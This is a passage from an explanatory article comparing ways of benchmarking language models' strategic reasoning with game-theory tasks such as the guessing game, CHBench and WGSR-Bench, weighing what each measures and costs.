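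These games also have limits as benchmarks. The ring game is new, so testers have no large body of human results to compare with. It also tests whether a model can carry out many steps of reasoning, while playing against people requires judging how many steps they will take. A model that can respond correctly to a level-9 opponent may still overestimate how far first-year students reason.

### Estimating levels from several games

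*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) used 15 two-player games with two or three options each, including the prisoner's dilemma and 11 randomly generated games. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, played each other for 30 rounds per game. Liu and colleagues then estimated the models' average levels from their choices, using both a level-k and a cognitive hierarchy model.

Payoffs can be a misleading measure of strategic ability. In one example, both players have the same options and payoffs. If one chooses at random and the other predicts this and responds perfectly, the random player earns an average of 3 points and the better reasoner only 0.5, because the better reasoner's best choice happens to benefit the other player more.

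Using several games makes the result less dependent on any one game, but the estimated levels still depend on the behavioral model used to estimate them. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average level under the level-k model, at 1.13, but ranked third under the cognitive hierarchy model, at 0.75. GPT-4o ranked first under the cognitive hierarchy model, at 1.25.

The prisoner's dilemma is also a poor test of reasoning level. Defecting is best whatever the other player does, so every level above 0 defects, and the game can't separate level 1 from level 2 or 3. A model that cooperates because its training made it cooperative will look as if it isn't reasoning.

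All six models had higher estimated levels of reasoning when they could see earlier rounds. DeepSeek V3's level-k estimate, for example, rose from 0.66 to 1.46. Liu and colleagues conclude that memory improves strategic reasoning. But their level-0 player still chooses at random in later rounds, so a model that only adjusts to what its opponent did last time can appear to reason more deeply. Nagel avoided this problem by measuring each step of reasoning from the previous round's average.

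Liu and colleagues also argue that using classic games doesn't give the answers away, because the prisoner's dilemma, for example, is a class of games with many possible payoff tables. But models keep playing familiar strategies after the payoffs change, which suggests that they can memorize one answer for the whole class.

### Wargames

Other researchers have moved to much richer settings. Yin and colleagues' WGSR-Bench (2025) uses wargames, in which players typically have incomplete information and must plan a series of moves against an opponent. Such a test can include skills that the guessing game leaves out, such as working out what the opponent wants and can do.

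A bad result in a long game can have many causes. A model might misjudge the opponent, misread the map, forget an earlier move or break a rule. Pechon-Elkins and Chun describe WGSR-Bench as focused on overall performance, not on estimating specific features of a model's reasoning. It also takes many games to separate similar players by overall results. They calculate that if one model wins 57 percent of its games against another, telling the two apart takes at least 356 games between them. Running that many is easy when each game takes one reply, but expensive when each takes dozens of moves.

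The four approaches compare as follows:

| Test | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing game against recorded people | Human opponents and a clear winner | The score depends heavily on who the opponents were |
| Zhang and Sarkar's games | Show at which step a model went wrong | Little evidence about judging real people |
| CHBench | Combines choices from many games | Estimates depend on the fitted model, and cooperation can look like shallow reasoning |
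| WGSR-Bench | A richer situation with connected decisions | Failures are hard to trace and repetition is expensive |

### The case for simple games

Despite the problems in their study, Pechon-Elkins and Chun's recheck shows an advantage of small games. They could correct the bluffing target because the game was simple enough to solve exactly. Nobody could have checked the target this way in a wargame without a known solution.

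Small games are also cheap to run. All 1,855 games in that study and some additional tests cost about $80 in model usage fees, so testers can afford to try several wordings and opponents and to check for blank replies.

Human data also exist for many simple games, so testers can compare a model with people who played by the same rules. The MobLab collection used in *BehaviorBench*, for example, contains about 380,000 choices by 76,000 people in seven kinds of games. This comparison is rarely possible with a new and complicated game.

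The guessing game is most useful when testers run several versions and keep the scores separate. For example, they could use these four:

| Version | Best answer | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| One opponent, p = 2/3 | 0 | The model missed the dominant choice |
| 17 computers that choose at random, p = 2/3 | About 33 | It misread the rules or didn't respond to the expected average |
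| A described group of students whose guesses are on record, p = 2/3 | About two-thirds of their average | It misjudged these people |
| A target of 20 plus two-thirds of the others' average, with all the others known to choose 60 | 60 | It repeated an answer from the usual game |

A model that answers 0 in all four has probably memorised the solution. One that is wrong only in its guess against students can follow the rules and respond to a known average, but mispredicts how people play. Both could have the same low win rate in *BehaviorBench*, although a better description of the opponents might help only the second.
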